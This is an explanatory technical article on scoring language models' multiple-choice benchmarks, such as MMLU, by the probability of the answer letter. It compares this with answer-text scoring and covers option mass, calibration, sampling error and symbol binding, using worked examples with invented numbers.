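# Scoring multiple-choice tests of language models by the probability of the answer letter

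## How a question is scored by its answer letter

Letter scoring is a way of marking multiple-choice tests for language models. The tester gives the model a prompt containing a question and its lettered options, then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer. The model writes nothing, so the tester has no reply to interpret. Papers also call the method first-token probability, symbol-based scoring or the multiple-choice formulation.

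The best-known use of answer-letter scoring is in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, on a new benchmark of 57 subjects, now known as MMLU. The method is still in everyday use. In November 2026, *Written Once, Read Differently*, a study of how a model's own earlier answers affect its later ones, measured general ability by the four letters' scores on MMLU questions.

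### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which usually has many tens of thousands of numbered entries. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that in Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, the letter D is token 35, while D with a space in front of it is token 423. A tester therefore has to decide which token's probability to read.

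*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains how a model generates text from a prompt. The model first computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Such a model is called autoregressive because each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. Letter scoring stops after the model computes the first probabilities, before software picks a token.

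The network's raw output for each token is a logit, a number that can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. All the probabilities are positive and they add up to one. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to each of them multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A lead of one unit makes a token e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as its rival, and a lead of three units makes it about 20 times as likely.

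Letter scoring works on both base models and instruction-tuned models, because both produce next-token probabilities. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and hold a conversation, and it usually receives its input in a chat template, a fixed format that separates the user's words from the assistant's reply. The two kinds differ in the scored position, the place in the prompt after which the tester reads the probabilities. This is at the end of a running text for a base model, but inside the assistant's reply when a chat template is used. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) start that reply with "Answer:" and read the letter probabilities right after it.

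### The test and its prompt

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions for MMLU by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The 15,908 questions range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options and one correct letter, so random guessing gets 25% right on average. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as examples and 1,540 for choosing settings. The test itself has the remaining 14,079, with at least 100 in every subject. Crowd workers with no special training got 34.5% right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would get about 89.8%, based partly on exam statistics and partly on educated guesses.

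The prompt opens with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and the name of the subject. It then gives the question and the four lettered options, and ends with "Answer:".

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the tested question, each with its options and correct letter. A zero-shot prompt has no examples. MMLU testers normally use five, and the original paper used the same five for every question in a subject. The examples don't change the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training); they only add text for it to continue. They work partly by establishing the format. After several questions in which a single letter follows "Answer:", the model is much more likely to produce another single letter, which is the reason Hugging Face gives for including them.

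### From the prompt to a score

The tester's software cuts the finished prompt into tokens and sends them through the network once, which is called a forward pass. At the scored position this yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The software looks up the four that belong to A, B, C and D and takes the largest:

answer = argmax z(ℓ), for ℓ in {A, B, C, D}.

"Argmax" means the letter at which the value is highest. The software then compares this letter with the answer key, records 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and averages over the N questions:

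accuracy = (number of matches) / N.

Scoring by answer letter involves no random draw, so a second run with the same model, prompt and software should give the same result. It takes one forward pass per question, whereas a written answer takes one per token.

This method requires access to the logits or to probabilities derived from them. *Mind the Gap* covers only models with public weights, because the companies that sell access to closed models do not return all the next-token logits. Even with open models, the software may not report the scores for the answer letters. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) used a program that returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. For the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, none of the four letters was among those tokens on any of 25,316 questions, under any of four prompts.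 Each letter still had a logit, and the largest could have been identified, but the program did not report them. When the researchers restricted the output to the four letters, no scores were missing. They still excluded the model from that experiment because they judged that it had not understood the task.

In the procedure Hendrycks and colleagues used, the model "produces probabilities for the tokens" A to D, and the letter with the highest probability is its prediction. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (weights), reached 43.9% accuracy with five examples and about 37.7% with none. Three smaller versions, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0% even with examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

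Those figures are now out of date. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists MMLU scores of 62.1% for Olmo 3 7B and 74.2% for Qwen3.5 4B, a base model with less than a fortieth of GPT-3's parameters. Examples helped GPT-3, but they do not always help current base models. In *Think Twice* (2026), five examples raise Qwen3 8B's score from 74.6% to 76.7% but lower Qwen3.5 9B's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many examples each model was given.

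### A worked example

Suppose a model's entire vocabulary is five tokens, which keeps the sums short, and that it gives them the following invented logits at the scored position.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit − 15) | Probability | Log-probability | Rescaled over the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.2 | 0.449 | 0.10 | −2.29 | 0.26 |
| B | 15.0 | 1.000 | 0.23 | −1.49 | 0.59 |
| C | 13.1 | 0.150 | 0.03 | −3.39 | 0.09 |
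| D | 12.7 | 0.100 | 0.02 | −3.79 | 0.06 |
| The | 16.0 | 2.718 | 0.62 | −0.49 | – |

The third column subtracts 15 from every logit before taking the exponential, which keeps the numbers small without changing their ratios. Real software subtracts the largest logit for much the same purpose, as *JET* (2026) explains. The exponentials add up to 4.417, and dividing each one by that sum gives the probabilities. The next column is their natural logarithm. The last column uses the sum over the four letters only, 1.699, as the divisor.

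B has the highest value in every column because each step from one column to the next preserves order. The exponential and the logarithm both rise whenever their input rises, and dividing all the letters' values by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. The chosen letter is therefore the same whether a paper compares logits, probabilities or log-probabilities, and the software could stop at the second column if only accuracy is needed.

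The most likely token is "The". A model with these probabilities would most probably begin a sentence, perhaps "The correct answer is", but letter scoring still gives it credit for B. Hugging Face has a similar example, a biology question on which the correct letter is more probable than the other three letters but the word "Zygote" is more probable than any of them.

### Option mass, and what rescaling throws away

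The four letters in the example hold 0.38 of the probability between them. This total is the option mass:

m = p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D).

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, define m as the total probability of any set of permitted answers, whether letters or full texts. The rescaled probability of a letter ℓ is p(ℓ)/m, so the rescaled probabilities of the four letters add up to one. Applying the softmax to the four letter logits alone, as *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) does, gives the same numbers.

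Rescaling discards the option mass, m. If all four letter logits in the example were 10 lower and the logit for "The" stayed the same, B would still be scored as the answer with a rescaled probability of 0.59, but m would drop from 0.38 to about 0.00003. The model would then almost never answer with a letter, whereas before it might well have done so, yet its accuracy and rescaled probabilities would be unchanged.

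Option mass varies widely with both the model and the prompt. Müller and colleagues tried four prompts, each with three solved examples, and averaged the option mass within each type of model. With a prompt that gave long instructions and ended in "Correct Answer:", the instruction-tuned models put 0.99 of their probability on the letters and the base models 0.24. With another that had no instructions and ended in "The correct answer is", the base models put 0.59 on the letters and the instruction-tuned models 0.36. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, went from 0.70 with the first of these prompts to 0.09 with the second. A tester who changes the model or the prompt should therefore measure option mass again.

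The researchers treated a high option mass, meaning the total probability on the answer options, as a sign that a model had understood the task. It is a reasonable check on format but a poor guide to accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt greatly raised their mass, but that accuracy fell substantially for some base models, including Meta's OPT 30B and the curie version of GPT-3.

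If the probability outside the letters, 1 − m, is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, it could not have changed the winner, because even giving all of it to the runner-up would not close the gap. Wiegreffe and colleagues derive this condition for a related problem, in which different wordings of one answer split its probability, and the same arithmetic applies here. In the worked example, 1 − m is 0.62 and the gap between B and A is 0.12, so the condition fails. A would overtake B if a little over a fifth of the probability on "The" led to sentences that end by choosing A and the rest led to no option. With an option mass of 0.99, the condition holds whenever the leading letter is more than one percentage point ahead.

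### Confidence and calibration

The rescaled probability of the chosen letter, 0.59 in the example, also serves as the model's confidence in its answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should get about 60% of questions correct among those it answers with a confidence near 0.6.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, commonly ten of them, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each:

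ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the bin's mean confidence. For example, suppose 1,000 questions fall into two bins. The first has 600 questions, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80. The second has 400, with a mean confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.45. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

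Papers define calibration error differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *Mind the Gap* uses bins of equal width and counts only the confidence in the chosen letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also use equal widths but include the probabilities of all four options. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of predictions into each bin and counts only the most likely option. Other papers instead report the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging and so gives large ones more weight.

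GPT-3's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy in the first MMLU results. Hendrycks and colleagues compared its average confidence with its accuracy in each subject and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points without examples in the prompt, and up to 14 points with them. In one question about the number of chromosomes in human somatic cells, GPT-3 wrongly chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence.

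Two years later Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, reported much better calibration in base models of up to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. They attributed part of this to the lettered format. The prompt lists the options before the model answers, and each option corresponds to a single token, so its probability is not split among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

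Instruction tuning tends to undo this calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the effect as well established, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured it on MMLU with six pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat template added another 2.7 points of ECE. For the smallest Gemma 3 model in the study, tuning and the template together raised ECE from 6% to 42% and accuracy from 49% to 58%.

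The direction of that finding is more certain than the exact figures. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an ECE of 6.6%, while *Mind the Gap* reports 0.5% or 2.6%, depending on which letter token is read. Sample size may explain part of the difference. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the 2026 study are whole multiples of 1/285, as they would be if it used five questions from each of the 57 subjects. In a small sample, a bin's measured accuracy differs from its true value by chance, and because ECE uses absolute differences, chance errors in either direction count as miscalibration. But this noise affects base and tuned models alike, and it could hardly produce a rise from 6% to 42%.

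Tuning often pushes the probabilities to the extremes. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for question after question, though Mistral's models were a notable exception. Confidence then hardly varies and no longer separates safe answers from doubtful ones. This problem can be invisible in the ECE. A model with a confidence of 0.80 on every question that gets 80% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. The researchers therefore plot accuracy against confidence instead of relying on ECE alone.

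Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same. Dividing all the logits by one positive number, the temperature, preserves their order, so the model's answers don't change. In the worked example, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the confidence in B from 0.59 to 0.39. Kadavath and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment made some models trained on human feedback fairly well calibrated on several tests. Two models with the same accuracy may therefore have very different confidence, and part of that difference may come only from the scale of their logits.

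### The probability of the correct letter

Accuracy records only whether the correct letter had the highest probability. The Brier score is a finer measure. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. In the example, the score summed over the four letters is 0.25 if B is correct and 0.90 if A is correct. Equal probabilities of 0.25 would give 0.75, so a confident error scores worse than an even guess. Some papers average over predictions while others sum over options, so their figures are on different scales.

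One can also use the probability of the correct letter directly as the score. It changes gradually as a model improves, while the answer to a single question flips from wrong to right at one point. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how well various scores follow training computation on each question, using five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct choice over the whole vocabulary correlated above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling over the available choices reduced that share to 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered it further. Other benchmarks, including MMLU's subjects, showed similar patterns.

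Accuracy under letter scoring is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong letters as well as the correct one. Suppose that as a model grows, the probability of the correct letter doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, while that of one wrong letter rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The model has improved by the first measure, but letter scoring now marks its answer wrong instead of right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score has the same problem, since it also depends on the wrong letters. The unrescaled probability of the correct letter is therefore the steadier signal for tracking a model during training, although it also rises when a model merely learns to reply with letters.

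### Sampling error

Even a score with no random draw in it has a margin of error, because the questions are themselves a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that might have been on the test. If a is the accuracy on N questions, the standard error is

SE = √(a(1 − a)/N),

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives a 95% confidence interval. For GPT-3's 43.9% on 14,079 questions this comes to √(0.439 × 0.561/14,079) = 0.0042. The interval is 43.9% plus or minus 0.8 points. (The version of the test set in wide use is a little smaller, with 14,042 questions according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page, which makes no practical difference.)

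The margin of error is wider for single subjects, which have as few as 100 questions in MMLU. GPT-3 scored 26% on the 100 questions in college chemistry, with a margin of almost plus or minus nine points, so the score is no evidence that it knows any chemistry. The formula for the margin is also doubtful at that size because it relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation that holds for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

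Comparing two models takes more care than reporting one score, because both scores have a margin of error. Suppose two models score 70% and 72% on 3,000 questions. If the results are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is 2.3 points, so the lead could be luck. *evalci* (2026) describes this situation as common on benchmarks of a few thousand items. In one public comparison that it re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Miller's remedy is to compare the models question by question. The same questions are hard for most models, so much of the luck is shared and cancels out. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points and the two-point lead becomes significant.

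Miller also recommends scoring by the probability of the correct token when the prompt makes the model answer in its first token. In an idealised true/false test where that probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores have a variance of 1/12. Rounding each score to 0 (wrong) or 1 (right) raises the variance to 1/4, so a tester would need three times as many questions for the same precision. However, the two methods estimate different quantities. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their mean is 0.67 while the accuracy is 0.75. Published MMLU scores are accuracies, so they cannot be compared directly with mean probabilities.

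## Why letters are scored instead of answer texts

The older way to score a multiple-choice test is answer-text scoring, in which the tester gives the model the question without its options and compares how likely each option's full text is as a continuation. Researchers also call this cloze scoring, after the school exercise of filling a gap in a sentence. OpenAI tested GPT-3 this way in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues tested it by answer letter on MMLU the same year.

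Answer-text scoring suits a base model's training, since it only requires the model to continue text. But it is hard to turn the probabilities of several words into one fair score, which is much of the reason for scoring letters instead.

### From token probabilities to a score

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, illustrate the problem with a question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It begins "Greenhouses are great for plants like", and the options include pizza, lollipops and French beans. The tester puts each option after the question in turn and reads the probability of every token in it. If option y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ and x is the question, then

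P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Raw scoring picks the option with the highest P(y | x). Software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives the same ranking. Each extra token multiplies P(y | x) by a number below one. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used testing program, points out that raw scoring therefore favours short options.

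Length normalisation replaces the total log-probability by its average over the tokens:

score(y) = (1/n) × log P(y | x).

This is equivalent to taking the nth root of the product. Unconditional normalisation instead divides by the probability that the same text has after a neutral prompt c, such as "Answer:":

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | c).

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive if the option is more likely after the question than after the neutral prompt, and negative if it is less likely.

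The following invented numbers for the greenhouse question show how much depends on this choice.

| Option | Probability of each token | Whole option | Log-probability per token | Log-probability per character | Whole option after "Answer:" only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 0.001 | 0.00100 | −6.91 | −1.38 | 0.00200 | 0.5 |
| lollipops | 0.0004, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.00018 | −2.87 | −0.96 | 0.00009 | 2 |
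| French beans | 0.002, 0.2 | 0.00040 | −3.91 | −0.65 | 0.00001 | 40 |

Raw scoring picks pizza, a common word that is a single token here. The average per token picks lollipops, because the later pieces of the word are nearly certain once the model has the first, and this raises the average. The ratio picks French beans, because the question makes that phrase 40 times as likely as it is after "Answer:" alone.

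OpenAI used the average per token for most of GPT-3's tests. It used the ratio for ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE (a set of English reading exams) because the ratio had given better accuracy on development questions. EleutherAI notes that OpenAI gave no other reason for the exception.

Another drawback of the average per token is that it depends on how a model's software splits text. Suppose another model gives "lollipops" the same total probability but treats the word as one token. The option's average is then −8.62 instead of −2.87, and it drops from first place to last. EleutherAI's program therefore leaves this score out and reports accuracy under raw scoring as "acc" and accuracy after dividing by the length in bytes as "acc_norm". Each character in plain English text is one byte, so in the example the model's answer would be French beans under "acc_norm" and pizza under "acc".

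### Competition between wordings

Answer-text scoring has another problem, which correcting for length doesn't solve. A model spreads its probability over every possible text, including many ways to say the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well favour "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. The probability given to "bathtub" isn't counted towards "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score highest even though the model put most of its probability on baths of some kind.

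Rewording an option can change the model's answer even when the option's meaning stays the same. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", "Canada" had the higher probability.

Their remedy is the ratio described above, with a neutral prompt adapted to the task. For a question about causes, the neutral prompt is the word "because". A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 and no examples, the ratio was the best rule or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA was 58.0%, compared with 43.8% for the average per token and 33.2% for raw scoring.

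The ratio was not the best rule on every test. On HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, the average per token reached 77.2% and the ratio only 53.5%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the wrong endings in HellaSwag are often strange whatever comes before them. If so, the ratio divides out useful information. On the easier half of ARC, raw scoring did best, with 73.5% against 63.3% for the ratio, perhaps because many correct answers are stock phrases.

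To check that competition between wordings caused the problem, the researchers used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One question is whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. In the original order, the model rated "it was 3:30AM" roughly 50 times less likely than "it was 3 AM", though both are good answers. The researchers then reversed the questions, so that the model scored the same text, "the bar closed", after "It was crowded so" and again after "It was 3 AM so". With only one text to score, no wordings compete, and the 3 AM and 3:30AM versions did equally well.

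Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw scoring does worse than the ratio. The accuracy results support this less strongly than this example does. Across eight model sizes, the reversal improved raw scoring for four, left one unchanged and made three worse. The largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the ratio on the original questions gave 89.2%. The reversed sentences are somewhat less natural, which may hide part of the benefit, but the ratio probably helps for other reasons too.

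Wiegreffe and colleagues add that the ratio introduces another competition, this time among questions. Choosing the option with the highest ratio is mathematically the same as choosing the option that makes the question most likely. If an option would answer many different questions, the probability is spread across those questions, so the ratio gives that option a lower score.

### The case for letters

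Robinson and colleagues argue that these corrections don't fix the underlying problem, which is that answer-text scoring confuses the probability of a sentence with the probability that it is the correct answer. If the question is which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*, the genuine line may get a low score because its English is unusual. A letter has no grammar or style, so its probability should reflect only how well the option answers the question.

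Scoring letters also lets the model compare the options, since the prompt lists all of them. Answer-text scoring shows the model one option at a time and compares only the finished scores. An option such as "all of the above" makes no sense when the model can't see the others. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio doesn't solve this.

Robinson and colleagues also claim that letters need no normalisation. They need none for length, because each letter is one token, but they may still need it for frequency. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) drops the length corrections when it scores labels but keeps the correction for each label's prior probability, since a model may give one letter a higher probability than another even without the question.

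The last reason to score letters is that it takes fewer forward passes. With n options, raw or length-normalised scoring of answer texts takes n passes per question and the ratio takes 2n, while scoring letters takes one. For the 14,079 test questions in MMLU, which have four options each, that means 56,316 or 112,632 passes instead of 14,079. Robinson and colleagues needed more than a week to compute a single answer-text result for MMLU through OpenAI's service, which limited them to 20 requests a minute. Across all their tests, answer texts took 4.3 times as many requests as letters. Letters reduce computation by less than they reduce passes, because a lettered prompt contains every option and is therefore longer.

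### How the two methods compared

Robinson and colleagues first compared the methods on three OpenAI models, with five solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was a base model. The other two were versions of GPT-3 trained further, InstructGPT to follow instructions and Codex on computer code. The table gives accuracy in percent. For answer-text scoring, it shows the best result from the three rules for each model and dataset. In StoryCloze, the model must choose the right ending to a short story. RACE-m is the middle-school part of RACE.

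| Dataset | GPT-3, text | GPT-3, letters | InstructGPT, text | InstructGPT, letters | Codex, text | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze | 76.4 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m | 57.2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

GPT-3 did worse with letters than with answer texts on all three datasets, while the other two models did much better. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 and InstructGPT are one point apart under answer-text scoring but 36 points apart under letter scoring. InstructGPT probably didn't know that much more elementary science. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to symbol binding, the ability to connect an option with its letter. They measured this ability separately by how consistently a model chose the same option when the options were reordered.

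They then ran Codex on 20 datasets, with as many solved examples as would fit in the prompt. Two of these, HellaSwag and MMLU, have no answer-text result with several examples. Scoring letters gave higher accuracy on 14 of the other 18, and the average gain was 9.7 percentage points. Answer-text scoring had an advantage in this comparison, because for each dataset the researchers used whichever of the three rules had done best on the test questions themselves. In practice, a tester would have to choose a rule in advance.

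The largest gap was 44.3 points, on Cosmos QA, a test of inferring what a passage doesn't state. Robinson and colleagues attribute it to irregular spacing in the dataset, which makes the answer texts improbable. Some of its questions also have "None of the above choices" as an option, which a model can't judge without seeing the others. Without Cosmos QA, the average gap would still be about eight points, so the overall result doesn't depend on this one dataset.

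Three of the four datasets on which letter scoring did worse (AG News, RiddleSense and Winogrande) tend to have very short options, often a single word, so length and phrasing matter little and answer-text scoring works much like letter scoring. The fourth, PIQA, contains questions about how to do everyday physical tasks. Many of them read like the first half of a sentence, which suits a model that continues text.

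A further experiment tested whether letters separate correctness from phrasing. The researchers randomly changed the capitalisation of the answer options, or inserted random spaces, and ran Codex again on OpenBookQA, StoryCloze and RACE-m. Random capitals lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points under answer-text scoring but only 1.3 points under letter scoring. Random spaces lowered it by 10.3 and 0.5 points respectively. This is good evidence for their first argument, at least for a model that handles letters well.

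Without examples in the prompt, scores were still 8.3 points higher on average with letters than with answer texts, but not on every test. On MMLU, letters gave 62.1% and answer texts 49.5%. On the first part of ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, Codex scored 33.2% with letters, no better than guessing among three options, and 45.3% with answer texts. With examples in the prompt, it scored higher with letters there too.

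### Listing the options without letters

Letter scoring makes two changes at once, because the prompt lists all the options and the scored answer is a symbol instead of a text. A hybrid format makes only the first change, listing the options without labels and scoring their texts. In the version used by Wiegreffe and colleagues, the question "kinetics change stored energy into" comes with the line "answer choices: snacks, naps, kites, or warmth", and the prompt ends with "The correct answer is:". The tester then compares the probabilities of "snacks", "naps", "kites" and "warmth" as continuations.

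The list shows the model which wordings are available, so "heat" should take less probability from "warmth". The model can also compare the options without having to connect them with letters. However, the hybrid still takes one pass per option, and normalising the scores of options of different lengths is still a problem.

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the hybrid with the two standard formats on six models, using MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, with one solved example in the prompt. The base models curie and OPT 30B lost accuracy with the hybrid's unlettered list too, so the letters can't be the only cause. The largest base GPT-3 did about equally well in all three formats. Two instruction-tuned models, Google's FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, did well only when the prompt listed the options.

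Another of their measurements suggests why listing the options can raise option mass without raising accuracy. Without examples, giving models the MMLU options but not the question raised option mass from zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised option mass by only about 3 more points, but accuracy by about 12. The list of options mostly shows the model what form an answer should take, and the model relies mostly on the question to pick the right one.

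The researchers advise testing base models on the question alone, scored by the ratio, and instruction-tuned models with lettered options and no normalisation. The ratio usually lowered accuracy for the strongest models. The advice is based on six models from 2022 or earlier. These included no confirmed pair of a base model and its tuned version, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

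### How letter scoring spread

Letter scoring was in use before anyone had systematically compared it with answer-text scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for MMLU to make the test easy to mark, because generated text is hard to evaluate and has no standard measure of quality. Taking the most probable letter as the model's answer made marking even easier.

DeepMind then used letters to test two of its language models, Gopher in 2021 and Chinchilla in 2022, on MMLU and a few other tests. These were the only papers on large language models Robinson and colleagues found that used letters, and neither examined how the format affected the results. Nearly every other developer scored answer texts, including Google for PaLM. Two more projects used letters in 2022, one to test Atlas, a model that looks up documents before it answers, on MMLU, and the other to test InstructGPT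 on medical questions.

Letter scoring probably spread more because MMLU grew in importance than because of any argument about method. Robinson and colleagues could compare their 69.5% for Codex with Chinchilla's 67.5%, the best MMLU result they could find, because both scores came from letters. A developer who reported an answer-text score would have risked looking worse for reasons unrelated to the model.

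Testing software made the method easy to adopt. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness computes the log-probability of any continuation of a prompt. A letter is a very short continuation, so the same code can score letters and full answers. Other groups wrote their own versions of MMLU, and by 2023 these could give noticeably different scores for the same model.

*Models Know Models Best* (2026) attributes the popularity of multiple-choice tests partly to their precise, reproducible criterion, which answer-text scoring shares. Scoring letters takes less computation than scoring answer texts, and the tester doesn't have to choose a length correction. Compared with having the model write an answer, it saves the work of interpreting the reply. In *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, the researchers have instruction-tuned models generate up to 2,048 tokens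 per question, then search the text for the answer. Because the software samples those tokens at random, a second run may give a different reply. Other testers use a second model as a judge, which takes more computation and adds errors of its own.

These savings matter most in zero-shot tests. Without examples to copy, a model may answer with a letter, a sentence or a long explanation, and a program that extracts answers must handle all of them. Letter scoring always returns one of the permitted options, whatever the model would have written. This also works for base models.

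### The objection from base models

A base model given no examples may not answer with a letter. In *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several base models to compare ways of cutting text into tokens. They tested the models without examples on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They scored the answer texts because base models have not learned to follow instructions and usually need examples before they produce option letters. Their models with about 8 billion parameters scored 42.2% and 46.1% on MMLU. These figures aren't comparable with published letter scores, because the format alone can change a result by more than ten points, as it did for Codex on MMLU.

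The objection is sound, but examples don't always make letters work. In Robinson and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3 was given five examples and still did worse with letters than with answer texts on every dataset. A low letter score from a base model can therefore mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it can't express it by letter.

*Global PIQA* scores answer texts for base models, dividing each option's total log-probability by its length in bytes, but warns that this format can also be difficult for them unless the prompt contains examples. It recommends generated answers instead for most purposes.

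Both methods remain in everyday use, and for small models the choice between them can reverse a finding. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested SmolLM2-1.7B, an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters, before and after quantizing its weights to four bits each. Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. They used HaluEval, a test in which the model must prefer a correct answer to a made-up one. After quantization, measured accuracy rose by 9.8 points when answers were scored by the average per token, and by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, when the same answers were scored raw. With letter scoring, it fell by 13.6 points.

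This case was extreme, but the two measures also disagreed more generally. Across the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, all with fewer than two billion parameters, the effect of quantization measured by letters had a correlation of only 0.10 with the effect measured by answer texts. Random measurement noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77.

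## When a model can connect letters with options

To do well under letter scoring, a model needs both knowledge and symbol binding, the ability to connect the option it chooses with that option's letter. A model without this ability may assign a high probability to the text of the right answer and still get only 25% of four-option questions right by letter.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* On MMLU with five examples in the prompt, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 26% by letter and 32% by answer text, while the one with 70 billion scored 68% and 65%. The smaller model therefore had a little knowledge that its letter score missed. The researchers also wrote an artificial test that required no factual knowledge, only choosing the option that matched a token named in the question, and only the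 largest model beat chance.

A rough formula shows how knowledge and binding combine. Suppose a model identifies the right option on a share k of the questions, manages to connect an option with its letter on a share b, and otherwise gives one of the four letters at random. If the two abilities are independent,

accuracy = bk + (1 − b)/4.

If a model identifies the right option on 80% of questions (k = 0.80), its accuracy is 25% when b is 0, 52.5% when b is 0.5 and 80% when b is 1. A model that identifies the right option on only 52.5% of questions but always connects options with their letters (b = 1) also scores 52.5%.

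### Consistency under reordering

To measure symbol binding, Robinson and colleagues asked each question in every possible order of its options, of which there are n! for n options. If c(i) is the number of orders in which the chosen letter belongs to option i, the Proportion of Plurality Agreement is

PPA = max c(i) / n!,

and a dataset's PPA is the average over its questions.

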